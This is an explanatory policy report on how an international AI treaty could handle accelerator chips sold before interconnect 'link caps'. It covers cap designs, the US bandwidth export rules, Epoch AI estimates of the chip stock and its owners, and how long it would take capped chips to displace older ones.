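# AI Chips Made Before Link Restrictions: How a Treaty Could Handle the Existing Stock

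## How link caps work and why chips already sold escape them

A link cap is a proposed treaty limit on which AI chips may exchange data with one another, how many may do so, or how fast. AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of these chips at once, which requires fast links between them. A government that controlled the links could therefore limit the size of training runs without taking the chips from their owners.

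Most proposals would have manufacturers build the link limit into the accelerator. An accelerator with this limit is a capped chip, and any other is a legacy chip, whatever its age or speed. Companies and governments already own millions of legacy chips. A treaty that capped only new production would let them keep using these chips for what the treaty forbids, at least until the chips wore out or fell too far behind newer ones to matter.

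### Why large training runs depend on fast links

A training run that needs C operations lasts C / (N × P × u) seconds, where N is the number of chips, P is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and u is the fraction of that speed reached in practice. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 nearly 8,000 years and 100,000 H100s about a month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what frontier developers use.

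Those chips must exchange results throughout training. In one common arrangement, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes a different share of the training data. At each of many thousands of steps, every group calculates how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The groups then average these changes and update their copies. For a model of 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one set of changes comes to 200 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabytes per second carries that in half a second, while a link of one gigabyte per second takes more than three minutes. Real runs do not follow these figures exactly, because engineers spread the traffic over many links and send data while the chips are calculating, but chips on very slow links would still spend most of their time waiting. Traffic is even heavier inside each group, because a large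 model does not fit in one chip's memory and the chips that share it must exchange intermediate results within every step.

Data centres carry this heaviest traffic over short distances. Within a server, and in newer designs within a whole rack, accelerators connect directly or through dedicated switches. Nvidia calls its version of these links NVLink. Between racks, data passes through slower network cards and switches. Nvidia specifies 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's NVLink connections, counting both directions. Nvidia's own H100 servers provide a 400-gigabit network port for each chip, which carries 100 gigabytes per second counted the same way. All of these links are called "interconnect", and a pod is a group of accelerators with fast links to one another and slow links to everything else. In an ordinary H100 cluster, the links inside a pod are about nine times as fast as the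 links out of it, and a link cap would make that ratio much larger.

### The fixed set and the adjustable cap

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed the fixed set in 2024. The manufacturer assembles accelerators into a pod and authorises them to form fast links only with each other. They can still communicate outside the pod, but only slowly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) traces one figure for the slower rate, less than one gigabyte per second, to a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls.

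Such a lopsided limit makes sense because using a trained model needs much less outside traffic than training one. A pod that answers questions takes in and sends out text, at a few bytes per word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a pod of 128 chips whose outside links would be fast enough for this text but too slow for gradients, the parameter changes that groups of chips must average during training. That version relies more on physical access to the site than on a feature in the chip, but the reasoning about traffic is the same.

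To enforce a fixed set by itself, a chip needs a root of trust, a small protected part of the hardware that its other security checks depend on. It also needs a record of which chips it is allowed to link with. O'Gara and colleagues add that chips should test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip in the pod or altered firmware (the low-level code that runs a device's basic functions), and should stop working if a test fails. However, accelerators in large clusters break down fairly often, and a pod with permanent membership would shrink each time. An authorised procedure for swapping in replacements would solve this, but evaders could attack that procedure.

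O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative, the adjustable cap, which has no permanent membership. Every chip has a cryptographic identity, and two chips check each other's identities before exchanging data. Each chip also stores a limit on how many others it may communicate with, which only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can authorise changing. The chips check the limit periodically and reduce their links if it has fallen. Each chip therefore needs secret keys that its owner cannot read, circuits for checking identities and signatures, protected memory for the limit, and a channel for receiving the regulator's instructions. That channel makes the limit adjustable, but anyone who could forge an instruction could raise it.

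Counting the chips in a cluster is hard because a server's main processor has information only about its local connections, and a switch only about the devices plugged into it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves an accelerator and restricting which chips get which keys. Chips without a shared key could not use each other's data, however the owner cabled them. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its connection to the server's main processor, but the NVLink ports would probably need their own.

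Ansari found in April 2026 that no chip yet enforced a limit of this kind, and rated chip-level restrictions "speculative", the lowest of four grades of readiness. Some of the parts exist in the H100, which has keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot (a start-up check that lets a device run only firmware signed by an authorised party) and attestation (a signed statement from the device about what it is running). *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to achieve adequate protection. Ansari cites a further four years for chips with such features to spread widely enough. On those figures, capped chips would take five and a half to eight years to become common, and manufacturers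 would keep shipping legacy chips for much of that time.

How much protection a chip needs depends on who might tamper with it. CNAS considers that where inspectors can visit occasionally, it may be enough for tampering to leave lasting marks on the chip. That might well deter a commercial firm with contracts and a reputation to lose, but not a state ready to break the treaty openly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges the relevant security features of current and next-generation AI chips unlikely to be robust, and cites several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets got past leading companies' hardware protections. It warns that a flaw could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Until their owners replaced them, those chips would be effectively uncapped, adding to the stock of older chips the treaty already had to handle.

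Better training methods could weaken both designs. Researchers have been reducing how much data separate groups of chips need to exchange, and Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the likely near-term benefits of fixed sets as modest and their long-term usefulness as doubtful. Ten billion parameters is small by frontier standards, so the result does not show whether slow links would suffice for a frontier model. Ansari also found no quantitative analysis of which outside rate would stop a frontier run without restricting other large-scale computing. If slow links become sufficient for frontier training, owners of capped chips will also be able to carry out forbidden runs, and legacy chips will offer no special advantage.

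### The loophole

The argument that legacy chips defeat a link cap has four premises:

1. The cap works only through a feature that manufacturers build into capped chips.
2. Legacy chips lack this feature, and the treaty does not add it to them afterwards.
3. Legacy chips can exchange data with one another at full speed.
4. Some party holds, or can obtain, enough legacy chips for a training run that the treaty forbids.

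It follows that this party can carry out the forbidden run without defeating the protection on a single capped chip.

A treaty has to make at least one of these premises false. A firmware update that restricted chips after sale would make premise 2 false, and equipment or rewiring that slowed the links between chips would do the same for premise 3. Declarations, searches and the retirement of old chips all target premise 4. Designers could target premise 1 by putting the cap in network switches instead of accelerators, but data centres also have switches that predate any treaty, and accelerators within a server can communicate without using the data-centre network.

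Premise 4 depends on both how many chips exist and who owns them. A run on 100,000 H100s would use only a small part of a world stock in the millions. But it matters a good deal whether a single company or state controls that many or an evader would have to collect them from hundreds of owners.

**A cluster built wholly from legacy chips** is the clearest way to escape the cap, which covers only new production. A company that already runs a large cluster when the treaty begins would not need to build or buy anything. Such a cluster is easy to notice when its owner sells computing to the public, but a state could disperse its chips. Scher and Thiergart expect violators of a ban on large training runs to work covertly and spread training over many sites, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium site that could take part. They conclude that inspectors might have to monitor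 even relatively small data centres.

**A bridge** involves far fewer legacy chips. The owner has mostly capped chips, in groups that are supposed to be separate, and uses a small number of unrestricted ones to pass data between the groups. O'Gara and colleagues raise this possibility for capped devices that an owner has tampered with, since an evader who needed only a few compromised devices would not have to break into every chip. A legacy chip would not need tampering. Its usefulness as a bridge depends on the terms of the cap. If capped chips reject fast links with any device that cannot prove its identity, a legacy chip gets the slow outside rate and adds little. But drafters may come under pressure to allow fast links between old and new chips, so that owners can keep mixed clusters running. That exception would let legacy chips serve as bridges, and even a few hundred undeclared chips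 would then be important.

**Stockpiling** happens before the cap applies. Once buyers expect a restriction, an unrestricted chip is worth more to them than the capped model that will replace it, and manufacturers can profit from meeting the demand. These purchases are legal, so chips that an inspector finds later are not a violation unless the treaty also covers chips from before its starting date. The stock also grows without deliberate hoarding. O'Gara and colleagues observe that manufacturers are producing chips without governance features in increasing quantities, and that every delay adds to the stock. They therefore consider methods that can work on existing accelerators especially valuable.

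### The US bandwidth threshold of 2022 and 2023

The United States has already regulated AI chips by link speed, though through export controls rather than a treaty. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send certain advanced chips to China, and BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. The rule covered chips that had both a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, to and from chips other than volatile memory, and a processing performance of at least 4,800. Processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Kendler (2022) gave the same two thresholds in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman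 Kendler*, at a public briefing in the month the rule was issued.

A chip had to meet both conditions to fall under the rule, so a manufacturer could exempt a product by lowering either one. Nvidia lowered the transfer rate. Its A100 had links of 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the threshold, while the A800, which it offered Chinese customers instead, had 400. Nvidia later offered the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Both new chips kept essentially the same speed for AI arithmetic as the originals. The rule also covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher rate, so lowering it with a software setting that customers could reverse would not have been enough. A treaty would need similar wording.

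The American threshold was a much weaker restriction than a fixed set. It limited the speed of each chip's links but not the number of chips a buyer could connect. A Chinese company could still build as large a cluster of A800s as it could afford, with somewhat slower communication. The cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second also left the links 400 times as fast as the one gigabyte per second that Ansari mentions for traffic outside a pod.

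The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the "interconnect bandwidth" criterion after a year, citing public comments, recent technological developments and its own analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old test from 17 November 2023. It kept the performance threshold of 4,800 but applied it regardless of the speed of a chip's links, and it added a threshold for performance density (performance relative to the area of the chip) to prevent further workarounds. The A800 and H800 exceeded the performance threshold and so came under the controls. BIS was still interested in on-chip restrictions, and CNAS points to a request for comment on the subject in the same rule.

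Neither version restricted the continued use of chips already in Chinese data centres. The 2022 rule required a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within China, so it didn't apply to a chip that stayed with its owner for the same use. A savings clause also let shipments already at the dock or on their way to a port on 7 October 2022 proceed without a new licence if they left before 7 November. The 2023 revision also required licences for transactions, so the A800s and H800s that Nvidia had delivered in the meantime stayed in service.

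The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew that advance notice invites stockpiling. When a commenter asked for longer delays before new rules took effect, it replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The 2022 chip controls took effect two weeks after their release, and Kendler confirmed at a briefing that 21 October was the last day manufacturers could ship computers containing the chips to China without a licence. Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, had even less time. A questioner at the briefing said both had received letters several weeks earlier that already required licences for chips including the A100 and H100, though BIS would not comment on the letters.

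One government acting alone could move that fast. Treaty parties would have to negotiate, sign and ratify in view of every chip buyer, then wait for capped chips to reach production, so a buyer who wanted a stockpile could have years to build it.

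## Measuring the stock of legacy chips

Whether legacy chips can defeat a link cap depends on how many there are and who holds them. Chip makers do not consistently publish their sales, so the fullest public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), where 1 H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100e. In May, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e.

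The stock is larger now. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in mid-2026, the total rose from about 12 million H100e to about 31 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs for Google, equivalent to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

As far as public evidence shows, all existing AI accelerators are legacy chips, since Ansari found none that enforced a link cap as of April 2026. A treaty would have to count even the A800 and H800 as legacy chips, because their slower links do not limit how many chips a buyer can connect. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 240,000 of these two models combined, roughly 1 per cent of the accelerators in Epoch's data.

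### Chips and H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts a chip into H100e by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPU v7, which performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead, so the chip counts as half as many H100e as it would in a 16-bit comparison. An earlier Epoch AI estimate used 16-bit speed for every chip. The choice rarely matters, because most chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but a treaty that adopted the unit would still have to specify one definition.

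Peak speed is also an imperfect guide to what a chip can do. Epoch AI notes that chips differ in the size and speed of their memory and the stability of their software, and that the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It can be far less accurate for running models. When Epoch rated chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic, it found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

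H100e also leaves out link speed. An A800 counts as much as an A100, about 0.32 H100e, although Nvidia cut the A800's link speed by a third. A total in H100e therefore measures how much arithmetic a stock of chips could perform, but not whether its owner could connect them well enough for a large training run.

Inspectors will also be looking for individual devices. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, a slowed-down model for China, with a combined capacity of only about 220,000 H100e. These chips would add little to a total of computing capacity, but inspectors would have to account for all 1.5 million of them.

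Counts of physical chips and counts in H100-equivalents (H100e) are easy to confuse because the totals for 2025 happen to be almost equal. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates both totals at roughly 20 million by late 2025. They match because millions of slower chips and a smaller number of much faster ones average out to about the speed of an H100.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing AI treaties, cites Epoch AI for a world total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" and attributes 1.12 million of them to China. The total is almost certainly in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's sales data include about 3 million chips that Chinese buyers obtained through official channels, with a combined capacity of 1.1 million H100e. An inspectorate that mistook the paper's figure for a count of devices might stop searching in China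 with nearly 2 million chips unaccounted for.

### Makers and generations

Adding up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in late January 2026 gives these totals:

| Maker | Chips sold (millions) | Capacity (millions of H100e) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Huawei | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
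| All five | 20.7 | 18.1 | 0.9 |

The figures for Nvidia and Google start in 2022 and stop at about the end of October 2025. The figures for the other three start in 2024. Amazon's are out of date because Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March 2026, according to its *Changelog*. That would leave Amazon with about 2.4 million chips, or about 1.1 million H100e.

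Capacity is concentrated in recent Nvidia products. Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 2.5 million of the newer Blackwell chips (B200s and B300s). A Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, so the Blackwell chips had about 1.5 times the total capacity of the Hopper chips. The two generations together made up a third of the devices and nearly 60 per cent of the capacity. An inspectorate with limited staff could reasonably begin with them.

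The stock has continued to shift towards newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million Blackwell chips in Nvidia's two main server designs, equivalent to about 8.6 million H100e. These chips, from a generation that went on sale in late 2024, account for more than two-fifths of the world's total capacity. The A100, the leading chip until 2022, accounts for less than 2 per cent.

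### How the estimates are made

For Nvidia, the calculation begins with the revenue from AI computing hardware that the company reports each quarter, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the institute uses Nvidia's comments to investors to split this revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

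Estimates of the number of chips based on revenue are sensitive to the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Press reports and analysts support prices across that range, partly because some buyers pay for a bare chip and others for a complete server.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided one direct check on Epoch AI's model when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals almost agree, but the shortfall in Blackwell chips alone is equivalent to more than a million H100e, and Epoch AI has not explained it. Huang's figure for Blackwell was actually 6 million, because he counted each of the two pieces of silicon in a package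 as a separate processor. If treaty parties failed to define a chip, they could honestly submit declarations that differed by a factor of two.

The evidence for other makers is weaker:

- **Google** does not disclose how many TPUs it buys. Epoch AI estimates what it pays Broadcom for them, then estimates a price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin.
- **Amazon's** figures now rely mainly on the company's own disclosure of Trainium2 volumes. Epoch AI has less confidence in them than in its figures for any other maker.
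- **Huawei's** come from outside analysts, and the institute warns readers not to take the error ranges too literally.

Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Revisions to the estimates can be just as large. The Trainium2 correction cut the estimated number of chips in that line by more than two-fifths. In January 2026, a revision to the TPU model raised the estimate of Google's capacity by 36 per cent but its chip count by only 5 per cent, because Epoch AI concluded that Google had moved to newer TPUs sooner than previously assumed.

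The data also exclude gaming processors, which some AI developers use, and the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for their own use, which are made in much smaller numbers. They also omit inventory that Nvidia and other makers have not yet sold, which a treaty would need to cover to prevent last-minute stockpiling. Retired chips are not subtracted, though Epoch AI expects the effect on the total to be small.

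A sold chip also may not be running yet. Makers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installation can then take weeks or months. About 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. The remaining 4 to 8 million were in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished data centres. Inspectors who visited only working data centres would miss them, and an evader could divert them without shutting anything down.

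### Owners and countries

Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that was in its own TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

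This concentration makes much of the stock easy to attribute. All five are large public companies that buy chips from a few suppliers, so an inspector could compare their declarations with the suppliers' records. The other 29 per cent, nearly 6 million H100e, is more scattered. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists CoreWeave and dozens of smaller companies that rent out AI chips, government-backed national projects, businesses that buy their own hardware, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. The remainder also includes chips owned by Chinese companies and the developer xAI, and chips whose owners are not publicly known.

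AI companies often train models on chips they don't own. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic probably to more than 1 million, and both rented nearly all of it. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. If a treaty did the same, Microsoft or Oracle would provide a full list of its hardware, but the treaty would need a separate rule to identify who was training models on it.

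Estimates by country differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI calculates from customs records and domestic production figures that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found shares of about 75 and 15 per cent, but only for the large clusters in its dataset. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

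The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises the Chinese share of world capacity to about 9 per cent. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Even when the country holding a chip is known, the building may also be unknown. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's capacity. A government negotiating a treaty may know more about its own territory, but its counterparts would have to trust that information or verify it.

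### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The earlier formula for the length of a training run can be rearranged to give the number of chips it needs. A run of C operations that must finish in T seconds needs N = C / (P × u × T) chips, where P is each chip's peak speed and u is the fraction of that speed it reaches. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order, then needs about 29,000 H100s to finish in 100 days.

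| Size of run (operations) | 30 days, 16-bit | 100 days, 16-bit | One year, 16-bit | 100 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 9,800 | 2,900 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 10²⁶ | 98,000 | 29,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 980,000 | 290,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 |

Those 29,000 H100s are about 0.15 per cent of a stock of 20 million H100e, so a treaty would have to account for more than 99.85 per cent of the world's capacity to rule out a single run of this size on hidden chips. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.5 per cent of the stock. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. On the same assumptions, it would need about 146,000 H100s, or 0.7 per cent of the stock.

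The number of chips an evader needs depends heavily on how long it can wait. Spreading the 10²⁶ run over a year cuts the requirement to 8,000 chips, or 0.04 per cent of the stock. A commercial developer would rarely wait that long, since competitors would release better models in the meantime, but a state might if it wanted a particular capability and expected the treaty to hold its rivals back.

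The number format matters less. An H100 works twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a training run needs half as many chips if they reach the same share of their peak speed. Epoch AI understands that major developers already use 8-bit formats widely in training. If poor links between several sites held the chips to only 20 per cent of their peak speed, the run would need twice as many.

About 11,600 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would match the capacity of 29,000 H100s, and they would fill about 160 of the company's 72-chip racks. At $43,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a B300, the chips would cost about $500 million. Many companies and most governments could afford that.

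These quantities are much smaller than the error in the sales estimates. One per cent of 20 million H100e would be enough for almost seven runs of 10²⁶ operations. When Epoch AI corrected its figure for Trainium2, it removed about 740,000 H100e, which would be enough for 25 such runs. Sales estimates could therefore expose a declaration that left out millions of chips, but not one that left out 29,000. Detecting the smaller omission would require records of individual chips.

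The smuggled stock in China shows that diversion on this scale is realistic. Even the low estimate of 290,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, if one organisation could collect the chips and connect them. They are presumably spread among many buyers, so a private company would struggle to gather them without attracting attention, but a government could requisition them.

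## Estimating when capped chips would dominate

A treaty could leave legacy chips alone and wait for capped chips to make up most of the world's AI computing capacity. That capacity roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. If every chip added that year had enforced a link cap, most of the world's capacity would have been capped by year's end. The length of a real transition would depend mainly on the growth rate and on how soon manufacturers could ship the first capped chip. Even after a fast transition, though, the old chips would still exist, and a forbidden run would be possible if there were enough of them, however small their share of the world's total.

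### The turnover formula

Suppose the world has capacity K on the day manufacturers switch to capped chips, and total capacity then multiplies by g each year. After t years the total is K × g^t. If owners retire no chips, K of that is still legacy capacity, so the legacy share is K / (K × g^t), or g^(−t). The legacy share falls to s after ln(1/s) / ln(g) years.

| Yearly growth factor (g) | Years to 50% legacy | Years to 10% | Years to 1% |
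|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 2.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 1.2 | 3.8 | 12.6 | 25.3 |

The top row uses the average growth in total capacity since 2022, which Epoch AI puts at about 3.3-fold a year. The second row uses the most recent yearly figure. Growth in new capacity may be a better guide to the next few years, because a stock whose yearly additions grow at a steady rate ends up growing at that rate too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the legacy share would fall to 10 per cent in two and a half years.

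Bogaart and colleagues mention some evidence that growth is already slowing further, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that the company had recognised no sales of it by the end of its July quarter.

Spending is a bigger uncertainty. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected capacity to grow two- to threefold a year, because the largest cloud companies were raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year and chips were becoming about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year and taking most of those companies' operating profits. It cannot keep growing by 70 per cent a year for long without a much larger economy. If spending went flat after 2.5-fold growth, yearly additions would still rise by 30 per cent a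 year as chips improved, and the legacy share would take 5.7 years to reach 10 per cent. If additions stopped growing, it would take 15 years.

The formula also assumes that manufacturers switch completely on a single day, which Nvidia has never done between generations. It began shipping the H100 in autumn 2022. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates imply that, of all the Nvidia capacity sold since the start of 2022, the older A100 and A800 made up 86 per cent at the end of that year, 23 per cent a year later and 9 per cent by September 2024. That transition was fast, and it happened during the surge of 2023. But Nvidia kept selling the older models until late 2023, and about 430,000 of them, or 42 per cent of all those sold from 2022 onwards, were sold after the H100 arrived. Sales of the H100 and H200 also continued during the move to Blackwell. Epoch AI records that they rose again in 2025,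 in the quarter after Nvidia had described that move as "nearly complete".

A treaty could set a firm date for ending uncapped production, but exemptions, or a chip-making state that stayed outside the treaty, would have a similar effect to Nvidia's overlapping sales. If a fraction e of new capacity remains uncapped, the legacy share can never fall below e, and the legacy stock keeps growing. If total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and only 5 per cent of new capacity is uncapped, the legacy stock would be 73 per cent larger after three years than on the day of the switch.

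Inspectors who count devices would see a slower transition than the table suggests, because each newer chip supplies more computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the total capacity of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent.

### The wait for the first capped chip

This turnover can't begin until manufacturers have designed and produced a capped chip. Three years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply the legacy stock by about 16 (2.5³), from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 to about 310 million by the end of 2028.

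The legacy share does not reflect the delay. It is 100 per cent before the switch, however large the stock is, and falls along the same curve afterwards. A treaty that reached 10 per cent legacy capacity two and a half years after the switch would look equally successful on that measure with 2 million H100e of old chips or 200 million, but an evader would have a hundred times as many chips to collect from in the second case.

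Stockpiling makes the problem worse because purchases brought forward add to the legacy stock and reduce later sales of capped chips. Suppose capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year and buyers bring forward half of the purchases they would have made in the first year of the cap. The legacy stock would then start 75 per cent larger. At the end of that year, legacy chips would make up 70 per cent of capacity instead of 40 per cent, and their share would fall to 10 per cent about seven months later than without stockpiling.

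Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate the whole transition, including the design work. They propose the "flexHEG", a processor that sits with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and checks whether its owner is keeping to agreed rules. This is a more ambitious device than a link cap, but in the version they estimate, manufacturers would likewise have to build it into the chip or its circuit board. The estimate has two parts:

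- **Redesign:** one to four years to add the feature to all leading accelerator designs.
- **Displacement:** a further 2.7 to 3.9 years until the older chips are no longer useful for frontier AI development.

The redesign and displacement estimates add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years, counted from when manufacturers begin active work. Petrie and Aarne call the redesign figure a rough estimate. Nvidia does not publicise its design schedules, and some of their sources put a major architectural change at three years from design to rollout. The displacement figure comes from Epoch AI data on each generation's share of installed Nvidia computing power. It measures the time from the launch of one generation until the previous one has lost its value at the frontier, and Petrie and Aarne note that this would take longer if growth slowed.

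The turnover formula can update the displacement figure. At 2.3-fold annual growth, the older chips' share of capacity would fall to about 10 per cent after 2.7 years and 4 per cent after 3.9 years. If old chips stop mattering to frontier developers at those shares, 2.5-fold growth would shorten displacement to between 2.5 and 3.5 years and the whole transition to between 3.5 and 7.5 years. With flat spending, displacement would take 5.5 to 9 years and the transition 6.5 to 13 years.

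Faster growth would shorten the estimate by only a few months, while a slump in investment could add years. Most of the remaining range comes from the time needed for the redesign, which governments can influence most easily, by funding the work or requiring it before a treaty exists. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, partly because companies planned to build so many data centres between 2025 and 2030 that later AI development might run on the same hardware. If manufacturers began only in December 2026, they would complete the transition between mid-2030 and mid-2034, assuming 2.5-fold growth.

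### A small share can still be enough

The capped share of capacity is a poor guide to whether someone can carry out a forbidden run. If the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, 20 million H100e of legacy chips would make up 10 per cent of it after two and a half years and 1 per cent after five. But if owners retired none of them, all 20 million H100e would remain at both points, enough for nearly 700 runs of 10²⁶ operations using about 29,000 H100s each.

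The A100 has already been diluted in this way. The A100s and A800s that Nvidia has sold since the start of 2022 are now a tiny part of the world's capacity, and a data-centre company might reasonably consider them obsolete. But if none have failed or left service, there are roughly a million of them, with a combined capacity of about 320,000 H100e. That is 11 times the capacity needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

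A treaty's drafters would reach opposite conclusions about chip production depending on which measure they adopted. If they wanted a low legacy share, they would want manufacturers to produce capped chips as fast as possible. Any other provision that reduced chip sales, such as a limit on new data centres, would slow the fall in that share. With growth of 20 per cent a year, the legacy share would take 12.6 years to reach 10 per cent, and if production stopped, it would fall only as legacy chips were retired.

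Slower production, particularly before the switch, would help drafters limit the absolute number of legacy chips. Three years of 20 per cent growth would multiply the stock by only 1.7, compared with 16 at the recent rate. For a ban on runs above a fixed size, the number of legacy chips is a better measure than the share of chips that are capped. Slow production would keep that share lower, but it would also leave far fewer uncapped chips to find.

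Neither measure accounts for who owns the chips. Dilution would not reveal 50,000 of them in a hidden military facility or make them slower.

### The case for governing only the frontier

Some arms-control problems become easier as the forbidden technology falls behind the permitted one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes an argument of this kind about limits on computing. A common criticism of such limits is that training methods keep improving, so developers need less and less computation to reach a given capability, and any fixed limit becomes obsolete. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements usually make large training runs more effective too, so developers with more computing capacity should stay ahead of those with less and can use their better models to defend against the weaker ones. They conclude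 that governing the "ever-moving frontier" is probably sufficient.

If they are right, legacy chips will quickly lose their importance. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for frontier training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, though it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. In 100 days, an evader with 290,000 H100s could complete a training run twice the size of Grok 4's, the largest known. But if frontier runs grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's level, they would match the evader's run after six months and be 32 times as large after three years. Even the entire 20 million H100e, running together for 100 days at the same efficiency, would perform only about 7 × 10²⁸ operations. Frontier runs would pass that in a little over three and a half years.

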